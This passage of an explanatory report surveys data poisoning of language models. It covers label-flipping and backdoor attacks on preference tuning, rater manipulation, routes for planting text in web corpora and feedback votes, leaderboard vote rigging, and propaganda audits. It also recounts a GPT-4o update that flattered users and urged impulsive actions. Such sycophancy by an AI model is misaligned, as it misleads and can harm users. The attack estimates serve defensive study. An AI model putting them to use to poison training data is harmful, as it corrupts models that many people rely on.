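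Apart from a penalty term, $g^\dagger$ is a sum over all the pairs, so doubling the dataset with similar honest pairs roughly doubles both the sum and the number of flips needed to reach the same target. This suggests that an attacker who wants to reverse something the honest data teaches must flip a certain share of the labels rather than a fixed number. That fits the finding that attacks on harmlessness without a trigger required flipping a quarter or more of the data.

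### Getting the same effect with fewer flips

Two sets of label flips that add up to the same change produce the same model. For example, if the dataset above also contained a pair with $v=(0.8,\,0.2)$, flipping that one label would have the same effect as flipping both A and B.

*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2026) uses this redundancy to reduce the label changes that existing attacks need. The attacker is an annotator who can set labels but can't change the prompts or answers. The method starts from a known attack and searches for the smallest change in labels that leads to the same reward model. It treats each label as a probability between 0 and 1, which makes the search a convex optimization problem that standard software solves reliably. It then rounds the probabilities back to ordinary labels.

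The reduction is largest when there are many more pairs than features, because many sets of labels then have the same effect. Kusaka and colleagues also prove upper and lower limits on the minimum amount of poison needed. In their synthetic tests, the minimized amounts fell between the lower limit and a simpler estimate about three to four times as high. The proofs don't guarantee that this estimate is an upper limit.

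They then tried the method on real models trained with DPO, which also changes the features. The original attack flipped 5% of the labels to make the model's answers longer. The table shows how many fewer flips the method needed, and how much longer the answers were than those of an unpoisoned model.

| Dataset | Model | Flips saved | Extra length, original attack | Extra length, cheaper attack |
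|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF (73,907 pairs) | Phi-3.5-mini | 13.4% | 44% | 40% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama-2-7b | 10.6% | 29% | 29% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama-2-13b | 8.2% | 25% | 37% |
| HH-RLHF (160,800 pairs) | Phi-3.5-mini | 30.4% | 55% | 27% |
| HH-RLHF | Llama-2-7b | 29.8% | 108% | 87% |
| HH-RLHF | Llama-2-13b | 20.0% | 163% | 127% |

On HH-RLHF, the attack that flipped fewer labels was also weaker. With Phi-3.5-mini, it flipped 30% fewer labels but had only half the effect. Simply flipping fewer labels without the method might have worked about as well there. The attacker would still have to flip at least 3.5% of the labels, or more than 5,000 pairs. On a third dataset, which had fewer training pairs than features, the method did not reduce the number of flips needed.

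The proofs also assume that the attacker knows the features and that the reward model reaches its exact optimum. For models with trainable features, Kusaka and colleagues show that an attack could in theory need much less poisoned data, but they consider this worst case too pessimistic to guide a defender.

### Adding poisoned pairs

Nika and colleagues study a very powerful attacker who adds new pairs instead of relabelling old ones. The attacker knows the whole dataset and the training method, and can write a pair of answers with any feature difference. But their goal is also demanding, because the trained model must come close to a complete target policy across all prompts.

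For DPO, Nika and colleagues prove that the attacker can always succeed with a number of pairs proportional to the size of the honest dataset. This is an upper bound, so a cleverer attack might use far fewer pairs, although Yang and colleagues cite the result as showing that an attacker needs that many.

The number an attacker needs has a separate lower bound:

$$\hat n\;\ge\;2\left\lceil\frac{\lambda}{2\xi}\Big(\lVert\theta^\dagger-\theta_{\text{ref}}\rVert-\sqrt{\epsilon'}\Big)^2\right\rceil-\bar n$$

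Here $\hat n$ is the number of poisoned pairs and $\bar n$ is the number of honest pairs. $\theta^\dagger$ and $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ are the weights of the target and of the frozen copy. $\epsilon'$ is the error the attacker tolerates, $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from $\theta_{\text{ref}}$, and $\xi$ is about 0.28.

When there is no honest data, an attacker needs many poisoned pairs to reach a distant target. With $\lambda=1$, a distance of 10 and no tolerated error, the attacker needs at least 360. This lower bound falls as the honest dataset grows, because the honest pairs might already support the target. With 100 honest pairs the bound is 260, and with 1,000 it is negative, so it gives no useful minimum.

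For a dataset of about 42,500 pairs, the size of the harmlessness data in HH-RLHF, and $\lambda=1$, the bound is positive only if the target is more than about 109 away from the frozen copy. A move that large could change the log-odds between two answers by more than 200. A change of 10 multiplies the odds by about 22,000, so a practical attack could stay far below a distance of 109.

The result therefore doesn't contradict the small poison shares in experiments. A backdoor also asks for much less than a complete target policy.

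Nika and colleagues also compare DPO with training a reward model and then applying reinforcement learning. They conclude that DPO becomes harder to poison, relative to the other method, as the attacker's target policy gets further from the frozen reference copy of the model. The comparison uses the same lower bound, so it has the same weakness for large datasets. It also assumes that reinforcement learning finds the best policy for the corrupted rewards, but PPO may not find it if the model rarely writes harmful answers.

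### Raters who vote strategically

A rater who doesn't want to damage a model may still distort their ratings to get one they like better. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study a system that estimates what each rater values and then picks the policy with the highest average value. They call a system strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting.

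They give an example with two raters and two possible answers. Rater 1 values only the first feature of an answer, and rater 2 only the second. Rater 1 can pretend to dislike the second feature as much as they like the first:

| Answer | Features | Value to rater 1 | Value to rater 2 | Total if both are honest | Total if rater 1 lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
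| b | (0.75, 0) | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

With honest ratings the system chooses answer a. After the lie it chooses b, so rater 1 gains 0.25 and rater 2 loses 0.5.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, one strategic rater can make the policy that one existing method learns almost arbitrarily bad, however many honest raters there are. The rater does this by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody really cares about. The method models each rater separately and gives all raters equal weight, so the result doesn't directly apply to a company that pools millions of votes.

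With $k$ raters, a method that completely prevents such manipulation (a strategyproof method) can guarantee at most $1/k$ of the best achievable average value, which is 1% for 100 raters. The proof builds on a classic theorem that a strategyproof voting rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. Both kinds of rule can produce very poor results. The $1/k$ limit is also a worst case, and a strategyproof method could do much better on ordinary ratings.

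Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a compromise that uses the median of the raters' estimated weights for each feature, together with cautious estimates. Suppose three raters give a feature weights of 0, 0.2 and 1. If the third rater instead reports 100, the average rises from 0.4 to 33.4, but the median stays at 0.2. The most a rater can gain by lying is roughly proportional to $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the number of features and $n$ is the number of comparisons each rater makes.

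This guarantee requires that a policy can adjust each feature independently and that every rater's comparisons cover everything the model might do. Most chatbot users rate too few answers to cover that much. A median also protects only against a minority of raters, so it would not help if the attacker's accounts were the only ones rating an invented animal. An attacker who wants the model to spread a falsehood can report that preference honestly, so removing the incentive to lie would not stop them.

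### Why the poison count might stay constant

In experiments by Souly and colleagues, the number of poisoned documents needed hardly grew with the amount of clean data. No established theory explains this or predicts the number, which varies with the set-up. In *SilentCall* (2026), a study of fine-tuning backdoors in tool-using agents, success also depended on the number of poisoned examples, but no run with fewer than 750 succeeded.

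The log-linear model does allow a constant count in one special case. Suppose that the trigger is a feature of its own that never appears in honest pairs, and that the attacker adds $k$ pairs whose answers differ only in this feature, by 1. If $\Delta$ is how far training moves the trigger's weight, then at the end of training

$$k\,\beta\,(1-\sigma(\beta\Delta))=\lambda\Delta.$$

The required $k$ does not depend on the size of the honest dataset, because honest pairs do not affect the trigger's weight. This calculation, made for this report, assumes that the penalty $\lambda$ stays fixed as the dataset grows. If the developer instead averages the loss over all pairs and keeps the penalty fixed, the required $k$ grows in proportion to the dataset. A real trigger also shares features with ordinary text, so clean data can affect it.

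Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, suggest that backdooring is easy because of feature learning, meaning that training changes the features themselves. They analyse a single artificial neuron that sorts random data into two classes, where some of the data carries a trigger and a false label. They calculate how strong the trigger must be for a given poison share $\pi$, measuring strength by how far the trigger moves an input away from ordinary ones.

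If the features are fixed, the required trigger strength is proportional to $\pi^{-1/2}$, where $\pi$ is the poison share. If the neuron can learn a feature that detects the trigger, the required strength is proportional to only $\pi^{-1/4}$. Cutting the poison share to a hundredth therefore requires a trigger ten times as strong with fixed features, but only about 3.2 times as strong with learned ones. In tests on simulated data based on three image datasets, the fitted exponents were close to these values.

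Seddik and Seddik present this as a mechanism for the near-constant count, but the required trigger strength still rises as the poison share falls. The poison share fell by a factor of about 22 from the smallest to the largest model that Souly and colleagues trained, so the neuron model implies that the trigger would have had to become 2.2 times as strong. Souly and colleagues used the same trigger for every model, and it worked on all of them. In the neuron model, success with a fixed trigger depends only on the poison share, so the number of poisoned examples would have to grow in proportion to the dataset. The analysis may help explain why small shares can work at all, but it doesn't explain why the count stays constant.

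## Can outsiders get text and votes into real training data?

The experiments and proofs so far start with the poison already in the training data. An outsider would first have to get it past moderators, crawlers and filters. Researchers have measured parts of this process for web text. For votes on a chatbot's answers, the evidence consists of the providers' policies and studies of related systems.

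### Lapsed domains and timed edits

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, examined two ways to place chosen content in a well-known dataset. In the first, an attacker buys expired domains that appear in a dataset's list of web addresses and replaces their content before the next user downloads it.

Most of the ten datasets the researchers studied pair links to images with captions. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images. To see whether people still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought six domains from each one and logged the requests without serving any images. They identified more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also looked for signs of a real attack by searching two datasets for domains that had changed both owner and images. The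 only match belonged to a domain trader showing advertisements.

This method matters less for language models. Someone who buys a lapsed domain can change an image but not its caption, and Common Crawl distributes copies of the pages it has collected rather than a list of links. The buyer could still plant text on the domain for later crawls to collect.

The second method targets Wikipedia. Editors usually remove vandalism quickly, but developers train on snapshots of the encyclopedia, and a false edit stays in a snapshot even if an editor reverts it a minute later. Wikipedia made its English snapshots twice a month and went through the articles in a fixed order, so Carlini and colleagues could predict when a snapshot would reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour. They used 18 months of edit history to measure how long reversions take, without making any edits themselves,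 and found that about 32% take more than an hour.

Combining the two, they estimated that 6.5% of well-timed malicious edits would end up in the snapshot. For Wikipedias in other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. They describe the 6.5% as the share of Wikipedia that an attacker could poison, but poisoning that much would require an edit to every article. At that rate, getting 250 poisoned articles into one snapshot would take about 3,850 timed edits, and Wikipedia would probably block the accounts long before that.

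Some maintainers acted on the findings. Six datasets now come with a cryptographic hash of each image, which changes if the file changes, and the most popular download tool can check these hashes. The check also rejects images with harmless changes, such as resizing. In an older dataset, 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million of them matched their original hash.

Carlini and colleagues suggested that Wikipedia's snapshots visit articles in random order, or that each snapshot be held back so that trusted editors' corrections could be included. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of reversions made in time from 50% to 90%. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but the paper reports no change to the snapshots.

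### From a web comment to a training document

Wikipedia is now a very small part of the training data for language models. Graf and colleagues put it at 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a public training corpus. In July 2026 they estimated how often an outsider could get text into a corpus through comment sections on ordinary websites.

They sampled 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl release and looked for comment sections. To avoid harming real sites, they edited only the archived pages, replacing existing comments with planted questions and answers that averaged 37.5 words. They then ran the pages through the text extraction and filters used for Dolma 3. The last column of the table applies their rates to a million crawled pages.

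| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left out of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Text extraction keeps the planted comment | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| The page passes simple rules on length, repetition and symbols | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| The page passes the test for English | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 1,340 |

The three filters together keep 5.5% of the pages that reach them, so the overall probability is

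$$0.034\times0.719\times0.055\approx0.0013,$$

or about 0.13%. (The paper's introduction gives 0.15%.) Graf and colleagues point out that this is more documents than all of Wikipedia contributes. The comparison assumes an attacker who comments on every page that has a comment section, which nobody could do.

Most losses seem to depend on the page rather than the comment. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, not much more often than pages with planted comments. When GPT-4.1 rewrote the planted comments over several rounds, using the filters' results as feedback, they did not survive significantly more often. The filters judge whole documents, so a few dozen words rarely change the outcome. Graf and colleagues did not measure it, but an attacker would probably gain more by choosing pages that are likely to pass, and could test them in advance because the filters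 are public.

### How many comments make 250 documents

Souly and colleagues needed 250 documents to plant their gibberish backdoor. At a probability of 0.13%, 250 surviving documents require attempts on about 186,000 crawled pages. But 96.6% of those pages have no comments, and an attacker's software could skip them at almost no cost. The number of comments that have to go up is much smaller:

$$\frac{250}{0.719\times0.055}\approx6{,}300.$$

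These numbers may be too high. The 3.4% includes comment sections that require an account, and in another count by Graf and colleagues, only about 23% of pages with comments accepted posts without one. That count covered 372,883 pages with comments, more than twice the total number of pages in the main sample, so the two sets of figures are inconsistent and the 23% may not apply. The researchers also posted successfully to their own test copies of WordPress, the most common comment platform, but a real site may block automated posts or hold them for a moderator.

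The estimate also assumes that the crawler will revisit the page after the comment appears. It covers only one public pipeline, and commercial developers may use different crawlers and filters.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o-mini paraphrase poisoned pages that had already passed the filters. Gibberish survived in only 1.2% of the pages, but fluent false claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%. Harmful answers survived in 70% of pages, but the accompanying trigger, which a backdoor needs in order to work, survived in only 6.7%.

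The next table shows what an attacker would need for 250 surviving documents under different assumptions.

| Assumption | Crawled pages to check | Comments to post |
|---|---|---|
| Every comment section accepts the comment | 186,000 | 6,300 |
| Only sections that need no account accept it | 820,000 | 6,300 |
| Every section accepts it, and the developer rewrites all pages; the comment makes a claim | 285,000 | 9,700 |
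| Every section accepts it, and the developer rewrites all pages; the comment is gibberish | 15.5 million | 530,000 |

Even in the first row, 6,300 comments might not be enough to plant a backdoor. A comment of 37.5 words has about 50 tokens, so 250 of them contain about 12,500 tokens, or 3% of the poison that Souly and colleagues used. The comments that passed the filters were also readable questions and answers, not gibberish. The smallest dose that Graf and colleagues tested for a preference between companies was 0.001% of the training tokens. For their largest model, that equals about 10,000 comments of this length, and getting that many through the pipeline would take roughly 260,000 posts.

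Advertisements did not give outsiders a way to put text into training data. Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl pages, because the crawler saves a page before its advertisements load. When they opened 10,000 pages in a real browser, most advertisements appeared, but inside frames whose contents a crawler cannot read as part of the page. The little text outside such frames was automatic topic suggestions and stray code, none of it from advertisers.

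### What providers may do with ratings

Users give their votes directly to the company that trains the model, so the votes don't have to pass through a web crawler. OpenAI's public summary of its training data does not mention ratings, but according to its help page *How your data is used to improve model performance*, OpenAI may use an entire conversation for training if the user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, even if that user has opted out of training in general.

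If a user doesn't rate a response, whether OpenAI can train on the conversation depends on the type of account. OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on* states that data sharing is on by default for the Free, Plus and Pro plans and off by default for business customers, education customers and API use. Organisations that use the API can choose to share feedback and other data, which OpenAI may then use in training. An attacker would presumably open a personal account.

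Anthropic's consumer policy is similar. According to *Is my data used for model training?*, the company trains on ordinary chats if the user allows it. When a user clicks a thumbs button, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train models on the feedback. It first separates the feedback from the user's ID, which protects privacy but could also make an attack harder to spot. Someone who later examined the training data could not see that 200 votes came from one account, so Anthropic would have to apply any limit on votes per account before separating the IDs.

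Both policies cover what the companies may do, but not what they do with a vote. A developer could use it as a label in preference tuning, which the attack by Hillel and colleagues requires. It could also use upvoted answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which would teach the model a planted falsehood even more directly. Or staff could read downvoted conversations to find faults, then discard the votes. The companies do not disclose how they weight or filter ratings, whether they limit the number per account, or how often they train on them.

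Such feedback has reached a reward model in at least one known case. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) recounts that OpenAI collected answers that ChatGPT users had flagged as untrue, added labelled comparisons, and trained reward models on them to make GPT-4 invent fewer facts. The flags therefore affected training, but so did labels from another source, which may have outweighed a false flag.

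### Who gives feedback, and how models learn from it

If few honest people rate answers on a subject, there are few votes to offset an attacker's. It is hard to find out how many do. Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 about the feedback buttons. More than three quarters were aged 18 to 34, and 63% were men. The researchers recruited through social media, programmers' forums and a paid survey site, where they screened people for chatbot use and feedback. The sample therefore can't show what share of all users vote, or which subjects they vote on.

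The researchers also argue that the buttons encourage users to judge answers quickly and individually instead of discussing them with each other. This would help an attacker, because nobody else can see a false vote or object to it.

Developers can also learn from what users write. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (September 2026), Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend extracted complaints and corrections from real conversations and asked language models to improve the answers with and without this feedback. The feedback raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one. These rates are approximate, because the automatic judge agreed only weakly with a human check on the real conversations. The experiment revised individual answers and did not retrain a model, but results like these give developers a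 reason to use such feedback.

A developer would want to leave out complaints that reflect only one person's taste. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a language model to filter these out, and it classified 47.9% of the feedback as relevant to everyone who might ask the same question. An attacker could try to pass this filter by presenting a falsehood as a factual correction. A second model used to judge the answers might not catch it. When only the answer written with feedback had fixed a problem, the judge chose that answer in 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. The study contained no hostile feedback, so it is unclear how often a false correction would get through.

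Frequent updates would let bad feedback take effect sooner. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, simulated small assistants that worked on 30 tasks a day and trained every night on the attempts that seemed to have succeeded. In one version, a second model judged success from the simulated user's reaction. It mistook polite remarks about failed attempts for approval, and three of the five assistants collapsed after training on those attempts on the first night. In a customer-service test, where users could not see whether the task had been done, 80% of the training examples were failed attempts that the customer had thanked the assistant for.

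Across 97 of these simulations, assistants with more failures among their lessons performed worse, with a rank correlation of −0.81. The users were not attackers, but a hostile user could give the same kind of misleading praise. The assistants were designed to run on a single person's device, so a hostile user would mostly damage their own copy. The damage would reach other people only if the model learned from many users at once. It is not publicly known whether any large chatbot retrains this often.

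### Vote rigging on comparison sites

Public sites that rank language models are the nearest case in which researchers have calculated what false votes could do. On Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, a user enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site calculates the ranking from these votes with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each language model a score $\xi$ and assumes that

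$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{e^{\xi_A}}{e^{\xi_A}+e^{\xi_B}}.$$

To promote a particular model, the attacker first has to recognise its answers. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) reports that a simple classifier that only counted the words in an answer could identify most models with more than 95% accuracy if the attacker chose a suitable prompt. The researchers then simulated an attack on about 1.7 million past votes. They write that moving a model by one place takes fewer than 1,000 votes, but in their own results, raising one model from fourth to third place took 1,236 votes and pushing another from third to fourth took 3,125.

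The attacker also needs many more prompts than votes, because the site picks the models at random. Even the easiest one-place moves took about 9,000 prompts. Raising Gemini 1.5 Pro from second to first place took 696 votes but 45,000 prompts.

An attacker can avoid much of this waste by voting on every pair. Scores are relative, so a vote that makes a close rival lose to a third model also helps the model the attacker is promoting. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) used the same set of past votes and found that a few hundred rigged votes could improve a model's rank. In one simulation, about 27,000 rigged votes raised a small Microsoft model by 15 places, compared with one place for the same number of normal votes.

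Later work suggests that rankings are fragile even without a large attack. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) found that removing 0.003% of the votes could change which models ranked highest. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, November 2026) tested several methods on a public set of about 100,000 LMArena votes. Many models gained two or three places when fewer than 2% of the votes were manipulated, and some gained 15 to 20 places with up to 10,000 added votes.

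Fleisig and colleagues also describe an attack that requires no false votes. If a model is unusually good in one language, its supporters can write all their prompts in that language and vote honestly. A system that looks for dishonest votes would not detect them. It would also miss an attacker who shapes a chatbot's training by asking only about subjects on which the desired answer already tends to win.

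All of these results come from simulations. In January 2025 the operators of Chatbot Arena knew of no attempt to manipulate the ranking. The site already used bot protection, rate limits and checks for suspicious voting, and was adding logins and CAPTCHAs. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* expresses the attacker's cost as

$$\left\lceil\frac{N}{m}\right\rceil c_{\text{account}}+N\,c_{\text{action}}+c_{\text{detector}}.$$

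Here $N$ is the number of actions (votes or prompts), $m$ is how many the site allows per account, and the three values of $c$ are the costs of an account, an action and the classifier. Without defences, the classifier accounts for nearly the whole cost, about $440, but with them the attacker pays mostly for accounts and actions.

The formula also applies to a chatbot's feedback buttons, but there the attacker doesn't need a classifier, because the product usually names the model. A coin-toss prompt gives the attacker something to rate nearly every time. But a chatbot's developer can ignore any rating it finds suspicious, whereas a ranking can't work without counting strangers' votes.

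False votes on a comparison site could become training data. The 100,000 votes that Fleisig and colleagues used are available on Hugging Face under a licence that permits reuse, so a developer could download them for preference tuning.

### How long a few hundred votes would take

The table assumes one vote per coin-toss prompt and two voting speeds, one for someone working nonstop and one for someone trying to look like an ordinary user.

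| Votes | At one prompt a minute | At 20 prompts a day |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3 hours 20 minutes | 10 days |
| 500 | 8 hours 20 minutes | 25 days |
| 5,000 | 83 hours 20 minutes | 250 days |

An attacker who casts only upvotes needs about twice as long. The first and last rows show the numbers of votes that changed the model's forced choices and some of its free answers in the laboratory. One account could cast several hundred votes in a day or a few weeks. The slower pace may matter little to the attacker if a provider stores feedback for years.

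Those 200 votes would count only if the provider uses ratings as training labels and selects them for training. A provider that trained on a random 1% of its ratings would use only about two of the 200. To have about 200 selected, the attacker would have to cast 20,000 votes, which would take about two weeks of voting day and night at one prompt a minute.

If the provider accepted at most 20 votes per account, an attacker would need ten accounts to cast 200 votes, which one person could still manage easily. Removing near-identical prompts would be a bigger obstacle, because the attacker would have to write a different prompt for almost every vote. Filters against prompts that dictate the answer, and honest votes on the same subject, could weaken the attack further.

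## What has been observed in deployed systems

A case in a deployed product counts as data poisoning only if it meets three conditions. Someone must have placed or altered material in order to change a model's behaviour. The developer must have trained the model on that material. That training must have changed the model's weights, so that the behaviour appears even without a planted page in the model's context.

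Leaked plans or a campaign's own statements can show that it intended to poison a model. It is harder to show that the campaign's text was in the training data, because commercial developers rarely publish that data. It is also harder to show that the text changed the model's behavior, because developers don't release a second version of the model trained without it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

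On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, finishing the next day. The updated model was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI reduced the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

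OpenAI trains its chat models by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. One update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes user feedback probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because such feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers.

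An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal gives a frank answer 0.6 and a flattering one 0.5, while a signal based on ratings gives them 0.4 and 0.9. With the primary signal alone, training favours the frank answer. If the developer adds the second signal with a weight $w$, the flattering answer wins once

$$0.5+0.9w>0.6+0.4w,$$

which is true for any $w$ above 0.2. The new signal can therefore reverse the outcome while counting for much less than the old one. OpenAI has not published its actual weights.

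OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared on 29 April and attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. It also describes thumbs ratings as something OpenAI uses to teach its models in general, while the second account presents them as an additional signal in this update, so it is unclear how much ratings had shaped earlier versions. The two accounts do confirm that ratings from ordinary users were used to train a commercial model. The company's data policies permit this use but do not show that it happened.

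The model mostly did well in tests before release, but none of the tests that could have delayed the launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI went ahead with the launch, which it later called the wrong decision. Its A/B tests look at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so they partly measured the same thing the new signal rewarded. A model that had learned to win approval through flattery would probably do well on them.

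The episode meets two of the three conditions. Ratings entered the training, and the behaviour stopped when OpenAI restored the older model, which suggests that the cause was in the new weights. But neither account mentions an attacker. The behaviour also can't be attributed to the ratings alone, because the update changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI published no comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without the rating signal.

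Aggregated ratings can thus contribute to a visible change in a deployed model even when the raters are sincere, as the experiments with simulated users had suggested. This is weak evidence about the upvote attack, because ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and ratings would change its general tone only if many of those users shared a tendency. A few hundred votes from one person would not change the general tone, though they might matter on a subject that nobody else rates.

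### NewsGuard and the Pravda network

Pravda is a network of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages. Viginum, a French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed the network in February 2024 and traced it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated that the network published 3.6 million articles a year and warned that it was probably meant to influence AI models, a tactic the nonprofit called LLM grooming.

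In *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested whether ten chatbots would repeat 15 false claims the network had spread. Each chatbot received three prompts about each claim. One asked about it neutrally, one assumed it was true, and one tried to elicit misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around the chatbot's safeguards. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the false claim, 48.22% debunked it and 18.22% did neither.

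To the question of why Ukraine's president had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, six of the ten chatbots answered as if the ban were real. (The app had never been available in Ukraine.)

The figure of one third includes answers to prompts written to produce misinformation, and NewsGuard also counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a warning to be cautious. The figure therefore does not measure how often an ordinary user would encounter these claims.

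The report is also inconsistent about how the claims reached the chatbots. It first says that the network infiltrates their "retrieved data", but later explains how false text in training data makes a model more likely to repeat it. Meduza (2025), a Russian news site based abroad, reported the findings under a headline about flooded training data.

The clearest evidence in NewsGuard's audit suggests that chatbots retrieved Pravda articles through search. Seven chatbots cited Pravda articles, and 56 answers linked to them. One answer cited an article dated 20 February 2025, two weeks before NewsGuard published the audit on 6 March. A developer could hardly have trained and released a model on that article so quickly, but a search tool could have found it within hours.

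Of the 151 answers that repeated a false claim, at least 95 had no link to the network. The chatbots might have found the claims on other sites, learned them in training or accepted what the prompt said. The audit's results don't show which of these happened.

### Topics with few reliable sources

Later the same year, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) reported much lower rates in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. On 22 April 2025, they gave 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2, running each prompt four separate times from Manchester and four from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers (8%) cited Pravda sites, and only four of these used the link to support a false claim.

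The researchers attribute the citations to data voids, topics on which reputable sources have published little or nothing. Five of their prompts came from NewsGuard, five closely matched obscure stories on Pravda sites, and three concerned broad claims that major news outlets had already debunked. Pravda was cited in 14 answers to the NewsGuard prompts and 20 answers to the prompts about obscure stories, but in none of the 96 answers to the prompts about broad claims. The researchers argue that if the Pravda network had successfully groomed the models, citations would have appeared for all kinds of prompts.

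This is good evidence about search, since a chatbot that finds reliable articles is less likely to draw on a propaganda site. It is weaker evidence about training, because a model doesn't cite the text it learned from, and so the absence of links can't show what is in its weights. Poisoned training data would probably also work best on obscure subjects, where little accurate text contradicts it, so the pattern that Alyukov and colleagues found fits both explanations.

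They also criticise NewsGuard for using obscure prompts designed to evade safety filters, for not publishing its coding scheme or the full set of prompts, and for not separating claims that chatbots repeated from claims they flagged. The first criticism applies mainly to one of the three prompt styles. The last is partly right, because NewsGuard had a separate category for debunks but still counted an answer with a mild warning as misinformation.

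The study's 416 answers came from only 13 questions, and except for Gemini, the chatbots' verdicts on a given question rarely changed between runs, so the sample is effectively smaller than it looks. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a falsehood, so the 5% average depends a good deal on which chatbots the researchers chose. They describe the study as preliminary and don't rule out that a campaign could deliberately target data voids.

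### The audits of 2026

Later audits confirm that the choice of questions strongly affects the result. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard to test six chatbots with web access on 15 false claims that Russia, China or Iran had spread since December 2025. They wrote one neutral and one leading question about each claim. The chatbots debunked the claims about three quarters of the time. NPR counted every other answer as a failure, including those that mixed accurate and misleading statements.

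NPR also compared the chatbots with search engines. A search engine failed if the only relevant links on its first page repeated the falsehood uncritically, and a chatbot failed if it did not challenge the claim at all. By this measure, chatbots did better than search engines, while the AI summaries shown above search results did worse. Google objected that the queries were rare and that many of the "failed" answers still gave useful context.

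The British think tank Demos examined a single source, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. The foundation presents itself as a human rights organisation, but it was founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner mercenary group, and is under US and EU sanctions. Demos took 50 claims from ten of the foundation's articles and collected 3,000 answers from five models (Euronews, 2026). Miller's *AI Manipulation* (2026) reports that 16.6% of the answers served the foundation's purpose. A further 30.9% discussed its claims without warning that the source was illegitimate. Most of the remaining answers rejected the claims, and InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the study, puts the share of direct rebuttals at 52%.

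This is the clearest of these cases of planted material appearing in chatbots, because the claims came from an identified operation. In one example, a Mistral model confirmed a false story about senior Ukrainian officials mining cryptocurrency at state power plants and cited the foundation. But Miller classifies the attack as manipulation of what models retrieve rather than their training data.

He also says that the sites are built for machines. His evidence includes the finding that 98% of the audited pages let AI crawlers extract unlimited text, but ordinary website software may allow this by default, so it's weak evidence of intent. flyingpenguin's blog post *Haversack of RAG* accepts that chatbots go along with leading questions about one time in six, but rejects the claim that Russia deliberately designed the sites for AI models.

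The highest rates come from the Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). The organisation chose topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets hardly cover. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims in 70% of its 128 answers, and Mistral Large did so in 71% of its 128. Many of these answers named the source or added a warning. Claude presented a claim as true in about 20% of all its answers, and Mistral in about 34%.

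One question was whether Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not. Over eight attempts, Mistral's answers ranged from reporting no evidence of the capture to stating it as fact. An audit's results can therefore depend on whether each question is asked once or several times.

| Audit | Answers | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
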